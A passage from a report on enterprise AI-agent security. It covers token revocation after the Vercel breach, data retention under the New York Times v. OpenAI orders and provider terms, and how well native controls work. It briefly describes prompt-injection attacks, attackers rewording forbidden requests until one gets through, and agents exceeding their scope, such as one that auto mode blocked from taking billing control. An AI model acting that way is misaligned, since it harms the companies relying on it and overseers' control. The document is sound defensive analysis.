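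Vercel's investigation shows why logs of read access are worth paying for. The company found the additional compromised accounts partly by analysing logs of environment variables being read. Without those logs, it could have seen that the attacker had been in its systems but might not have known whose settings they had read. It would then have had to warn every customer who could have been affected, or risk missing some.

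Logs also have to last until investigators need them. Many Google Workspace plans keep records of OAuth activity for six months, according to Trend Micro. That was long enough to cover an attack that began in February. But if the Vercel employee had signed up when the suite came out in June 2025, the record of the original approval would have expired before the investigation.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its tokens

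Switching off an agent stops the program but may leave its tokens valid, and a thief who has copied a token can use it without the agent. Revoking the token tells the service that issued it to refuse it from then on. Context.ai shut down its consumer product in March, but its statement does not mention revoking users' tokens at that time.

Revoking an agent's access also does not necessarily stop the agent. A sales agent that loses access to the customer database may continue to work with what it has already read, and it could still email a customer list through a mailbox connector that uses a different token. The company therefore needs to both stop a misbehaving agent and revoke its access. When someone has stolen a token, revoking it is more urgent than stopping the agent, which may only interrupt legitimate work.

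Many services issue two kinds of token. An access token gives access to the service and often expires within about an hour. A refresh token lasts much longer, and the application uses it to get new access tokens. The 60-minute limit in the earlier example applies only if the thief has just the access token. A thief who also has the refresh token, and whatever else the service requires to use it, can keep renewing access until someone revokes the grant.

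Revocation may not take effect immediately, because some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether it has been revoked. A revoked access token can then keep working until its one-hour lifetime ends. A company should find out in advance which services work this way and ask for shorter token lifetimes where the data is sensitive.

Any secrets the attacker has read must be replaced separately. Removing Context.ai's access to Google Workspace would not have changed a database password the attacker had already copied from Vercel, so the database's owner had to create a new password and disable the old one. Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects, or even their accounts, would not remove the risk, and told them to replace the secrets first. A customer who deleted the project first might also have lost the easiest list of what to replace.

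A company can rehearse this with a test agent and made-up records. One person copies the agent's token and uses it to read the records, while another notes when the first log entry and the first alert appear. The security team then stops the agent and tries the copied token again. If it still works, the team revokes the grant and keeps trying the token until the service rejects it. The test provides measured times for the formula, and it may show that nobody on duty has permission to revoke the grant.

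## New York Times v. OpenAI: what outside providers keep

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying millions of its articles to build AI models. The copyright lawsuit also affected businesses that had nothing to do with the news. For four and a half months in 2025, a court order made OpenAI keep chats and API responses that it would otherwise have deleted. The order affected these businesses only because OpenAI held their data. It did not follow from a stolen token, as the Vercel incident did, or from a misbehaving agent.

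### The preservation order

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The news organisations wanted to find ChatGPT answers that reproduced their articles, and users' deletions could have removed some of them. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats and API content within 30 days. Under the order, it had to keep this material in a separate store, which it said only a small legal and security team could open.

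OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) sets out which customers the order affected.

| Customer | Did the order apply? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes |
| API without zero data retention | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |
| API with zero data retention | No, because OpenAI stored nothing |

The order therefore affected any company that had built its own agent on OpenAI's API, unless the company had zero data retention. If the agent produced 10,000 responses a day and OpenAI deleted each one after 30 days, OpenAI would normally hold about 300,000 of them. By September 26, when the obligation ended, it would have held the 30 days of responses that existed in May plus another 136 days' worth, or about 1.7 million. The company might not have noticed at first, because OpenAI did not publish its explanation until June 5, more than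 three weeks after the order.

The preservation order did not affect enterprise customers or zero-retention customers, but for different reasons. Judge Wang clarified at a hearing on May 27 that the order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI still stored those conversations for as long as each customer's administrators chose, so a judge in another case could order OpenAI to keep them. Zero-retention customers did not need an exclusion, because an order to stop deleting data has no effect on data the provider never stored.

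A court can sometimes order a company to start recording data it would not otherwise keep. In 2007, a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, to keep data about its users' requests that had existed only in its servers' temporary memory. Such orders are unusual, and they cannot recover responses that a provider has already discarded.

### How a court overrides a deletion promise

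OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and conflicted with its privacy commitments and European data protection law. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objections. Dataconomy reports that Stein cited OpenAI's terms of service, which allow it to preserve data when legally required.

OpenAI says it removes deleted Enterprise conversations within 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them", and it uses almost the same words for the API. Negotiating this exception away would not have protected a customer, because a contract between two companies does not bind a court. Customers could limit their exposure earlier, when they decided what data to send and whether to obtain zero data retention.

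In October 2025, the two sides agreed to end the order. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to return to normal deletion for most new data from September 26. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI describes the remaining material as data from April to September 2025. It probably starts in April because chats that users deleted in mid-April had not yet been permanently deleted when the order arrived.

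OpenAI agreed to keep preserving output from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the news organisations had listed, including that of the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald. This smaller obligation applied wherever the users were. OpenAI says in its public update that it no longer has to keep new user data indefinitely, which is true for most customers but not for these accounts.

### The 20 million chats

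The preservation order did not itself require OpenAI to hand over chats. In November 2025, Wang ordered the company to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI had drawn the sample at random from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample therefore contained nothing from the months of the preservation order. It also left out API customers and the Enterprise, Edu and Business plans.

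OpenAI wanted to produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld the order to produce all 20 million conversations, according to the National Law Review (2026). He found that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

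OpenAI complied, and says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it first removed or masked personal and other private information and restricted copying and printing. Those steps protect people's names better than a company's secrets, because a price or a delivery date does not look like personal information. If an employee pasted a draft contract into a personal ChatGPT account in 2023, the sample could include it. The sample excludes business plans, but that does not help a company whose staff used consumer accounts for work.

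In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs. They dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In a motion for sanctions on July 9, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had kept too little. They said it had deleted billions of conversations or compressed them so that nobody could search them, and that deletions continued after the preservation order. They also complained that OpenAI had redacted the 20 million chats so heavily that they were "unusable". These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI did not immediately respond when O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, asked for comment. The dispute shows how little an ordinary customer, who has only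 the provider's word, can check. Two years of litigation and repeated court hearings had not settled what OpenAI kept and deleted.

As of November 2, 2026, Stein had not decided whether training on the articles was fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The last written arguments were due on November 6, and the court had set no hearing date when it approved that schedule in March (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). A ruling on fair use would not by itself let OpenAI delete the stored chats from 2025, which it will presumably have to keep until the litigation ends or the court agrees to their deletion.

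### The copies from one task

The case involved customer data held by one company, OpenAI. An agent can send the same information to several companies in a single task, and each may keep a copy.

Suppose a furniture maker's contract with a timber supplier is about to expire. A buyer at the company asks an agent to read the contract, find out whether the supplier is in financial trouble and draft a negotiating note. The contract is in another company's document service, and the agent uses a model hosted on a cloud platform.

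| Who may keep a copy | What it receives | What determines how long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The request, contract, search results and drafts, if it runs the model itself or the cloud shares them | Its terms for that model |
| Cloud platform | The same text, if it hosts the model, plus any files the agent saves | The model's terms and the customer's settings |
| Web-search tool | A query such as the supplier's name and "insolvency" | The search service's terms |
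| Connector's vendor | The request for the contract, and often the contract itself | The vendor's terms |
| Agent's memory | Facts saved for later, such as the highest price the buyer would pay | Whoever sets its expiry or deletes it |
| Customer's own logs | Tool calls, and sometimes whole prompts | The customer's log policy |

The model provider or cloud host usually receives the contract more than once. A language model has no memory of earlier calls, so the harness typically sends the conversation again at each step. Once the agent has read the contract, the harness can include the text in its requests to plan a search, interpret the results and write the note.

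OpenAI points out that a harness running on the company's own computers may still send prompts, retrieved documents and tool results to a remote model, so this text can leave the company. A search query can also be revealing, even if the contract isn't sent with it. If several buyers search for the same supplier's name and "insolvency" in one week, the queries suggest that the supplier's customers are worried.

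An agent's memory is easy to overlook as a place where data is kept, because it is meant to be useful. The agent might save the highest price the buyer would accept to help with next year's renewal. If the buyer then deletes the conversation, the saved price may remain, and a colleague's agent might retrieve it if the two agents share a memory.

The furniture maker's own logs may last longer than any provider's copy. Cowork's activity stream includes the text of prompts, while Claude Code's includes it only if the customer opts in. Clinton advises customers to settle any privacy concerns before they turn on Cowork's stream. OpenAI recommends recording who authorised an action, what the agent did and what changed, with as little of the content as possible. A company that pays for zero data retention but stores every prompt in its own security system for a year still has the data, and a court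 can order it to hand over those logs too.

### Default terms and zero data retention

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for every API feature. Customers can keep their content out of these logs through zero data retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring, but both require OpenAI's approval.

Some API features separately store what OpenAI calls application state, which is data the feature needs to work, such as a saved conversation or a searchable collection of documents. A customer therefore has to check each feature its agent uses as well as the logs. Even when a customer has zero data retention, OpenAI can exclude a model from that customer's arrangement, and it keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them.

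Amazon Bedrock's retention terms depend on the model. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that Bedrock does not store inputs and outputs, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* now lists exceptions. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps classifier-flagged traffic for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask for zero retention. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days. AWS may also store and review images that appear to show child sexual abuse.

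In 2025, Microsoft could store prompts and responses from its Azure OpenAI service for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, though approved customers could opt out of both the storage and the related human review. Google Cloud cached Gemini inputs and outputs for up to 24 hours unless the customer turned caching off, and could log prompts its systems flagged as suspicious. Bedrock's recent changes are a good reason to check the current terms for the exact model before relying on any of these figures.

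Who can read retained conversations also varies. Anthropic says none of its staff can read them by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it, which creates a log entry that the reviewer cannot alter. For Fable models on Bedrock, AWS does the reviewing, and Anthropic does not see the content.

### Compulsory retention on the newest Claude models

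By default, Anthropic requires the prompts and outputs of its most capable models to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform that offers them, including other companies' clouds. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models as Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the corresponding Mythos models. Anthropic's other models remain under each customer's existing terms.

The platform determines who holds the data, as Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains.

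| How the customer buys the model | Who holds the retained data | Where the customer turns retention on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform, directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | Each workspace |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Each workspace |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Account or project, in each region |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Google Cloud | The customer's cloud environment |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not specified | Each Azure subscription |

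Claude on Amazon Bedrock is easy to confuse with Claude Platform on AWS. AWS stores the retained data for Bedrock customers, but Anthropic stores it for Claude Platform on AWS customers. In Foundry, a customer that already has zero data retention must create a separate Azure subscription for the covered models and should ask Microsoft and Anthropic which of them stores the data.

The arrangement on Bedrock has already changed once. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, customers had to turn on a setting that let AWS share their data with Anthropic. AWS withdrew the model three days later, and InfoQ (2026) then advised teams that had enabled the setting for a whole account to restore zero retention. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the old setting still exists but no longer shares data, and a newer one allows only AWS to review the data.

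Bedrock enforces the customer's choice well. If the furniture maker selects zero retention and its agent calls Fable 5.2, Bedrock rejects the request with an error. An administrator can also prevent anyone in the organisation from choosing a weaker setting. Allowing review for Fable does not cause AWS to keep data from models that don't need it, such as Claude Opus 4.8. But the setting applies to only one region. If the company selects zero retention in Virginia and later moves the agent to Ireland, each model's default applies in Ireland until someone configures that region.

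When a developer sends a request to Bedrock with storage turned off, AWS may still keep the response for safety review on some models, though the developer can't retrieve it. Only the zero-retention mode guarantees that AWS stores nothing.

Eligible organisations can avoid the requirement for now, because Anthropic offers them zero data retention on the Fable models for their own internal applications. The offer is a temporary step towards a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. AWS will end the option for Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock on December 31, 2026, and will then keep all traffic for up to 30 days. A company that adopted one of these models in the autumn for its zero retention should find out before the end of the year what will replace that option.

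*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) treats the change as a reversal by Anthropic, which it was for eligible customers. Everyone else still has the 30-day rule, which Anthropic also applied to Fable 5.2 when it released the model in November. Anthropic requires "at least" 30 days of retention, while AWS promises "up to" 30. A customer legally required to delete data after 30 days should ask which wording its contract follows.

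### Where data leaves the main contract

The furniture maker may have excellent terms with its model provider and cloud platform, but those terms don't cover copies of its data that the agent sends to a search service with separate terms or to a connector run by another company. The same can be true when an outside security service inspects the agent's tool calls, as Copilot Studio allows.

Microsoft runs both the platform and Grounding with Bing Search, a search tool for agents. Even so, its 2025 terms excluded the tool from Microsoft's standard data protection agreement and warned that data sent to it would leave the customer's compliance and geographic boundary. The tool sent Bing a search query, not the whole conversation. The query needs to contain only the supplier's name, but the model writes it and could include a confidential detail from the contract.

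Google's terms in 2025 allowed it to keep more. When a customer used Grounding with Google Search, Google stored the prompt, the context supplied with it and the answer for 30 days, and could use them to debug the service. The stored data could include the timber contract if it was in the prompt. Turning off Gemini's caching to achieve zero retention did not prevent this storage. Google also offered Web Grounding for Enterprise, which did not log customer data but searched a smaller part of the web.

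Data retention varies more across connectors because each vendor sets its own terms. If the document service logs every request for 90 days, zero data retention at OpenAI or Anthropic does not shorten that period. The vendor may also pass the data to companies it uses for hosting or error reports. The added exposure is small when the vendor already stores the contract, as it does here, but larger when the agent sends the contract somewhere new, such as a translation connector that nobody in the legal department has reviewed.

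### Encryption, regional hosting and DLP

Encryption does not stop a model provider from keeping a copy of a prompt, because the provider has to read it to respond. Customer-controlled keys are more useful, because revoking a key can make stored copies unreadable. But revocation affects only copies the provider encrypted with that key, and the search service and the connector's vendor will have their own copies.

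Regional hosting controls where a provider stores data, but not how long the provider keeps it. A New York court issued the preservation order, and OpenAI had to set aside European users' data too, until the October agreement released it. Data can also leave the chosen region, because Bedrock can spread requests across regions to find spare capacity. For models with compulsory retention, AWS stores the data in the region that processes the request. A company that needs its data to stay in Germany therefore has to restrict cross-region routing as well as choose a German region.

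DLP rules act before the data leaves. A Purview label might keep the timber contract away from the agent altogether, which would prevent all later copies. But once the agent is allowed to send the text, DLP rules cannot control what the recipient stores. The company could remove prices and names first, but the agent cannot write a useful negotiating note without the prices.

### Why providers want the data

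Providers have good reason to keep prompts for a while, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Each version may look harmless or like a single failed attempt, but the whole series is obviously an attack. Attackers can also spread espionage and extortion campaigns over many sessions.

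Retention can also protect the customer. Willing reports that some of the misuse Anthropic found involved credentials stolen from its business customers, and that Anthropic considered this misuse difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. If a thief uses the furniture maker's API key from another computer, the company's own agent logs will not show those prompts, so the provider may have the only record. Thirty days of retention would cover the median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations, but not the much longer median for espionage.

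Customers also have practical reasons to want their data deleted. The provider's copy can leak, a court can demand it, and in a regulated industry keeping it may break a rule even if nobody opens it. Anthropic discussed its policy with more than 100 business customers, and many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models that retained data. Willing adds that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models because of the 30-day requirement.

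OpenAI is trying to detect misuse without storing the content. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately. It also previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers at the time. Customers will need to know what the signal contains and how long OpenAI keeps it, because a record that an account triggered a warning about weapons research could be sensitive even if it contains no prompts.

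Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keep monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls, and customers can choose fully automated review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic charges nothing for this, although customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. Anthropic describes the privacy as the same as under zero data retention. That is reasonable if the customer mainly worries about Anthropic holding its data, but the prompts still exist. Someone who sued the furniture maker could ask a court to order the company to preserve them, which would mean stopping its automatic deletion.

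## What the controls caught and missed across the cases

In most of the eight cases, the built-in controls worked as designed, and the harm or risk came through something the company had allowed. The table lists each threat with the control meant to stop it.

| Threat | Native control | What it stops | What remains | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | Content filters and egress controls | Many known attacks, and data sent to unlisted destinations | Attacks that resemble ordinary work, and leaks through approved destinations | EchoLeak |
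| Excess permission | Separate identities and narrow credentials | Calls outside the credential's scope | Everything the credential allows, intended or not | PocketOS |
| Misuse of an approved tool | Policy rules and automatic review of actions | Calls over a limit, and some that go beyond the user's request | Permitted calls made for the wrong reason | AgentCore's $90 refunds; Anthropic's incident-response agent |
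| A changed connector | Allowlists, pinned versions and scans | Connectors and releases that nobody approved | Changes on a vendor's server, or in a release approved without inspection | Postmark-mcp |
| Stolen access | Sign-in checks, token expiry and revocation | Many stolen passwords, and tokens that have expired | Use of a valid token until someone notices | Vercel and Context.ai |
| Mislabelled or leaked data | Sensitivity labels and DLP rules | Processing of labelled data in the applications covered | Unlabelled data, and faults in the control | Copilot's confidential-email fault |
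| Outside retention | Zero data retention | Storage by one provider, with exceptions | Copies held by search tools, connector vendors and the customer | The New York Times v. OpenAI |
| Agents that nobody has registered | Inventories and discovery tools | Nothing until an administrator acts on what they find | Agents on other platforms and employees' computers | Vercel, where an employee connected Context.ai's agents |

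### Controls that refuse by rule and controls that estimate

Some native controls compare a request with a fixed rule. AgentCore refuses a $500 refund when the cap is $100, and an egress control refuses any destination not on its list. The result is the same however an attacker words the request. A rule can still be wrong or missing, and the Copilot fault shows that a vendor's error can stop a correct rule from applying.

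Other controls, such as prompt-injection filters, Claude Code's auto mode and alerts for unusual behaviour, estimate whether something is harmful. They can catch a request that the agent's permissions allow, as auto mode did when it blocked an agent from taking administrative control of billing. But their error rates vary with the material they check. The best filters caught more than 90% of attacks from public collections, while others missed nearly all the attacks that Shah hid in cloud logs. Error rates also vary when people approve requests, because reviewers get tired.

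DLP combines fixed rules with judgment. A fixed rule blocks confidential files, but a person or a classifier has to decide which files are confidential.

Few companies start with a list of what an agent may do. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between systems. Only a quarter chose explicitly defined permissions as one of their two main controls for AI, fewer than chose any other option. Human oversight, outside containment and guardrails ranked near the top; in this survey, guardrails meant instructions and constraints built into the AI itself. Yet *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 69% of the same respondents agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat.

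One plausible explanation, from Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, is that companies find it hard to define what a new agent needs and don't want to break the workflow that made it useful. They plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but he says they rarely do.

Automatic blocking also seems to be rare when an agent exceeds its scope. In a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 11% said their organisation blocks the action automatically, 38% said it requires a person's approval, and 24% said it requires a log entry.

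### Why each gap existed

Often the customer had a suitable control but had not switched it on, or had set it too loosely. Vercel's "sensitive" setting was off by default, and AgentCore applies no refund limit until the shop writes one. Geordie describes two more controls that customers have to turn on themselves. Amazon's older Bedrock Agents can return a proposed action to the customer's own software instead of carrying it out, but a team has to choose this for each group of actions. In Microsoft's Foundry agent service, developers turn on approval one tool at a time.

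A customer can close this kind of gap without waiting for the vendor, though Microsoft charges extra for some of its controls. Unused checks appear to be common in software development. *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* (Riley, 2026) describes a cloud security vendor's survey of 2,800 security executives and practitioners. On average, their organisations enforced fewer than three of the eight pre-release checks in the survey.

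In the confidential-email fault, the customers' settings were right, but Microsoft's software ignored labels in two folders. Microsoft could fix that problem by correcting the code, whereas a filter with a 5% miss rate will keep missing attacks even when it is working properly.

Other gaps involve facts that never reach the platform, such as whether a kettle is really broken or who is holding a valid token. More detailed logs would not supply them. Someone has to get them from another source, as a shop does when it requires a warehouse scan before a refund.

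One incident can have several of these causes, and the companies involved may disagree about which mattered most, as Crane and Railway did. A vendor has an incentive to blame a gap on settings, because settings are usually the customer's responsibility. The customer has the opposite incentive, so neither side's account is enough to establish which cause mattered most.

### Work that passes between platforms

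Most companies run agents on more than one platform. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), 5% of organisations used a single platform, 44% used two or three, and 43% used four or more. Each platform checks and records what happens on it. When an agent passes work to another platform, the receiving agent may get only a short request, without the conversation that led to it.

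Suppose an equipment supplier has a sales agent on one platform and a billing agent on another. The sales agent can give discounts of up to 15%, and the billing agent can take up to 10% off an invoice to settle a complaint. A customer wants 25% off a $40,000 machine and mentions that its last delivery was late.

The sales agent gives the full 15% discount, which brings the price down to $34,000, and adds a note to the order about the late delivery. The billing agent reads the note as a complaint and takes off another 10%, or $3,400. The customer pays $30,600. If the machine cost the supplier $32,000, the supplier loses $1,400 on the sale.

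Both agents stayed within their limits. The sales log contains a permitted discount, and the billing log contains a permitted credit. Neither shows the total reduction of 23.5%, which is more than either agent could have given alone. To reconstruct the sale, an investigator would have to match an order number in one system with an invoice number in the other. The billing log might record only the shared account that connects the two systems. A running total in AgentCore would not help, because it covers only calls through AgentCore's own gateway.

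Approvals can get lost in the same way. A sales manager might approve the 15% on condition that the customer gets nothing more, but the condition may never reach the billing agent. Geordie cites user reports that approval requirements in Microsoft's products do not always carry over when one agent hands work to another. Those reports are weak evidence, but they suggest that the problem can arise even within a single vendor's products.

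*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a longer chain of agent actions at an unnamed technology company. A Salesforce agent closed deals, and an Oracle agent recorded the revenue before the full costs were visible. An SAP agent bought the outside services needed to fulfil the contracts, while a Workday agent raised sales commissions. Every action was authorised, but after nine months an internal audit found 87 deals on which the company had paid more in commission than it earned.

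The company had separated duties, an accounting safeguard that keeps one person from controlling every step of a transaction. But it checked each system separately for conflicts, and this one arose only from the combination of all four. Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, which advises companies on such controls, and they do not say whether the company in their example is real. The example is therefore better evidence of how the failure could happen than of how common it is.

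Passing a request between platforms can also hide who received the data. In an example from Obsidian Security's *Obsidian vs Native Agent Controls* (2026), a Salesforce administrator builds a Copilot agent that signs in with the administrator's credentials. An employee with no Salesforce licence asks it for a customer list and gets one. Copilot's log shows that the agent ran, and Salesforce's log shows a request from the administrator's account. Neither log shows that someone without Salesforce access received the list.

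Obsidian sells a product that connects such records, so it has an interest in presenting the gap as large. An investigator could perhaps match the times in the two logs, but only after something raised suspicion. Salesforce's log would raise little suspicion, because administrators often retrieve customer lists.

Many companies don't separate agents from people in their records, which makes agents' actions harder to trace. Riley reports that 53% of organisations in the Palo Alto Networks survey log agents' activity under a developer's identity or access token. An investigator then has to work out which actions the developer took before looking at what the agent did.

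### Agents that nobody has registered

Built-in controls apply only to agents that use the platform. If an employee writes a script that uses a personal access key to send customer emails to a model, the company's platforms give the script no identity, apply no policy to it and keep no record of its decisions. An employee can also bring in someone else's agents, as happened at Vercel.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that 82% of organisations had found at least one previously unknown agent or automated workflow in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. The most common places were internal automation and scripts (51%) and language-model platforms, including custom assistants (47%). Developer-made workflows and business software with built-in automation were each cited by 40%.

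In the same survey, 68% said they were highly confident in their view of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance treats this as a contradiction, and for many companies it probably is. But a company that searches carefully will find more unknown agents than one that never looks, and will then have better reason to be confident.

Forgotten agents add to the problem. Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, so a project can end while its agent keeps its credentials. Even if the agent is idle for months, someone who steals those credentials can still use them, and people may have forgotten who is supposed to revoke them.

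The number of unsanctioned agents is a poor measure of the risk they pose. In *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents*, 54% of organisations reported having between 1 and 100 of them. A company with one harmless note-taking assistant and a company with dozens of agents handling customer records would both fall in that range.

### How common the gaps are

Survey figures from 2026 for how often agents cause trouble vary widely, partly because the survey questions differed. The highest figure in the table comes from a survey of 600 chief information security officers. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* that this figure includes any incident linked to an agent, so it does not measure how many were serious.

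| Sponsor | Respondents | What counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity | 445 | A security incident involving an agent | 47% | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Cequence Security | 202 | An agent acting outside its intended scope or authorised access, including near misses | 65% | TechInformed |
| Token Security | 418 | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% | Cloud Security Alliance |
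| Illumio | 1,100 | At least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | 76% | Lagonsin |
| Trellix | 600 | An insider incident linked to an agent or other autonomous system in the past year | 95% | Pogorelec |

The two 65% figures count different things, so they do not confirm each other. In the survey that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) carried out for Cequence, the 65% combines the 29% of respondents who reported measurable harm with the 36% who caught the problem before it caused material harm. According to TechInformed, EMA does not break down the harm by type or severity, so a brief disruption and a large data leak may count equally.

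EMA's sample is also small. Even if EMA had chosen its 202 respondents at random, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. All worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and 71% worked at organisations headquartered in North America. Some organisations were still evaluating agents before deploying them, which may have lowered the figure.

Illumio's 76% figure covers an even broader range of problems. The most common, reported by 35%, was an AI recommendation that would have created a security risk if followed. About a quarter reported each of the more serious problems: an AI tool connecting to a system without approval, accessing data it should not have, and taking an unauthorised action.

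The same survey found that 70% of organisations now let AI act without sign-off in some cases where a person's approval was required a year earlier. A company could answer yes whether it had stopped reviewing meeting invitations or had started letting an agent change its production servers. The answers about particular tasks are more informative. Only 29% were comfortable letting AI deploy code changes without supervision, and 26% were comfortable letting it grant or revoke access.

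Illumio also found that 84% of respondents claimed to see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. That second standard is demanding, since a company with one unlogged agent would fail it. Still, two surveys with different wording produced similar results. In EMA's survey, 46% could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the past 30 days, and in the Palo Alto Networks survey, two in five could not reconstruct what an agent had done. This agreement makes poor records one of the better-supported findings, even though all three sponsors sell security products.

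Survey answers suggest much faster detection and response than investigations do. Trellix's respondents said they took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. Mandiant's median dwell time was 14 days, and Ponemon's average for containing an insider incident was 67 days. The kinds of incident differ, but survey respondents can also describe only the incidents they know about, and may better remember the ones that went well.

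The same problem may explain why EMA's respondents rarely heard about an agent's behaviour from outsiders. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that only seven of the 202 organisations usually first learned of such behaviour from a customer or partner. In Mandiant's investigations, an outside organisation notified the victim in 34% of cases. EMA's respondents may have fewer hidden problems, or they may not have found them yet.

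### How sponsors can colour the results

Sponsored research often reports a shortage of what the sponsor sells. Cequence paid for the EMA report, which recommends checking agents' actions as they happen, and sells a gateway that does this. *Agents Without Guardrails* (Dasher, 2026), a post by Cequence's head of marketing, presents the survey results and then promotes the gateway. Token Security and Zenity each paid for a Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped write the questions, although the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

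None of this makes the figures false, but a sponsor can influence a survey without changing any answers, by asking only about problems its product addresses or by counting near misses as incidents. It can also describe the results in the most alarming way. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their permissions. In the same press release, Zenity's chief executive says such violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". That figure seems to include everyone except the 8% who answered "never", even if their violations were infrequent.

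Details can also change between a survey and its publicity. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* states that organisations had paused or abandoned 31% of agent pilots. According to TechInformed, EMA asked what had happened to most of the pilots that did not reach production, and 31% of respondents said they had been paused or abandoned. The press release therefore reported a share of respondents as a share of pilots. Dasher writes that 47% of companies cannot reliably list their agents, while TechInformed describes the same 47% as lacking an automated, central inventory. A small company with an accurate spreadsheet can reliably list its agents but has no automated inventory.

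Security managers who answer surveys have reason to report problems if they want a larger budget, and to play them down if they fear blame. Pogorelec reports that 69% of the security chiefs in Trellix's survey worry about their own liability. Respondents may also overestimate how much they can see. In a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders by the data-security company Rubrik, only 23% claimed full visibility of their agents, and IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports that Rubrik thought even that figure was probably too high.

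Surveys by organisations that do not sell these tools provide a useful check. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), which covers more than 3,400 people in auditing, security, privacy and related work, also found limited human oversight of AI decisions and little confidence that organisations could stop an AI system quickly. ISACA is a professional association that does not sell agent gateways, though it is not entirely disinterested because it earns money from training and certificates.

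### What published incidents cannot show

Attacks that a control stops seldom become public. When AgentCore rejects an oversized refund or a network blocks a connection to an unfamiliar destination, the company may never look at the log entry. Published incidents can therefore show that a gap exists, but not how often a control fails.

Incident reports alone can't show which of two filters is better, because they leave out the attacks each filter stopped. A filter that misses ten of 10,000 attacks in a year stops 99.9% of them, and one that misses ten of 20 stops only half, but each leaves ten incidents to report. Tests such as those by Shah and by Waibl and colleagues do count the attacks that failed, although the attacks in a test may not resemble the ones a company receives.

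The incidents that become public are also unlikely to be typical. PocketOS's customers noticed the missing bookings by the next morning, but a shop that loses $90 at a time to false refund claims may never find out. Security companies publicise attacks their own products found, as Koi did with postmark-mcp. Anthropic chose to describe an incident-response agent whose unexpected behaviour turned out well. Misuse is probably least likely to become public when outsiders don't notice it, it would embarrass the company, and no law requires the company to disclose it.

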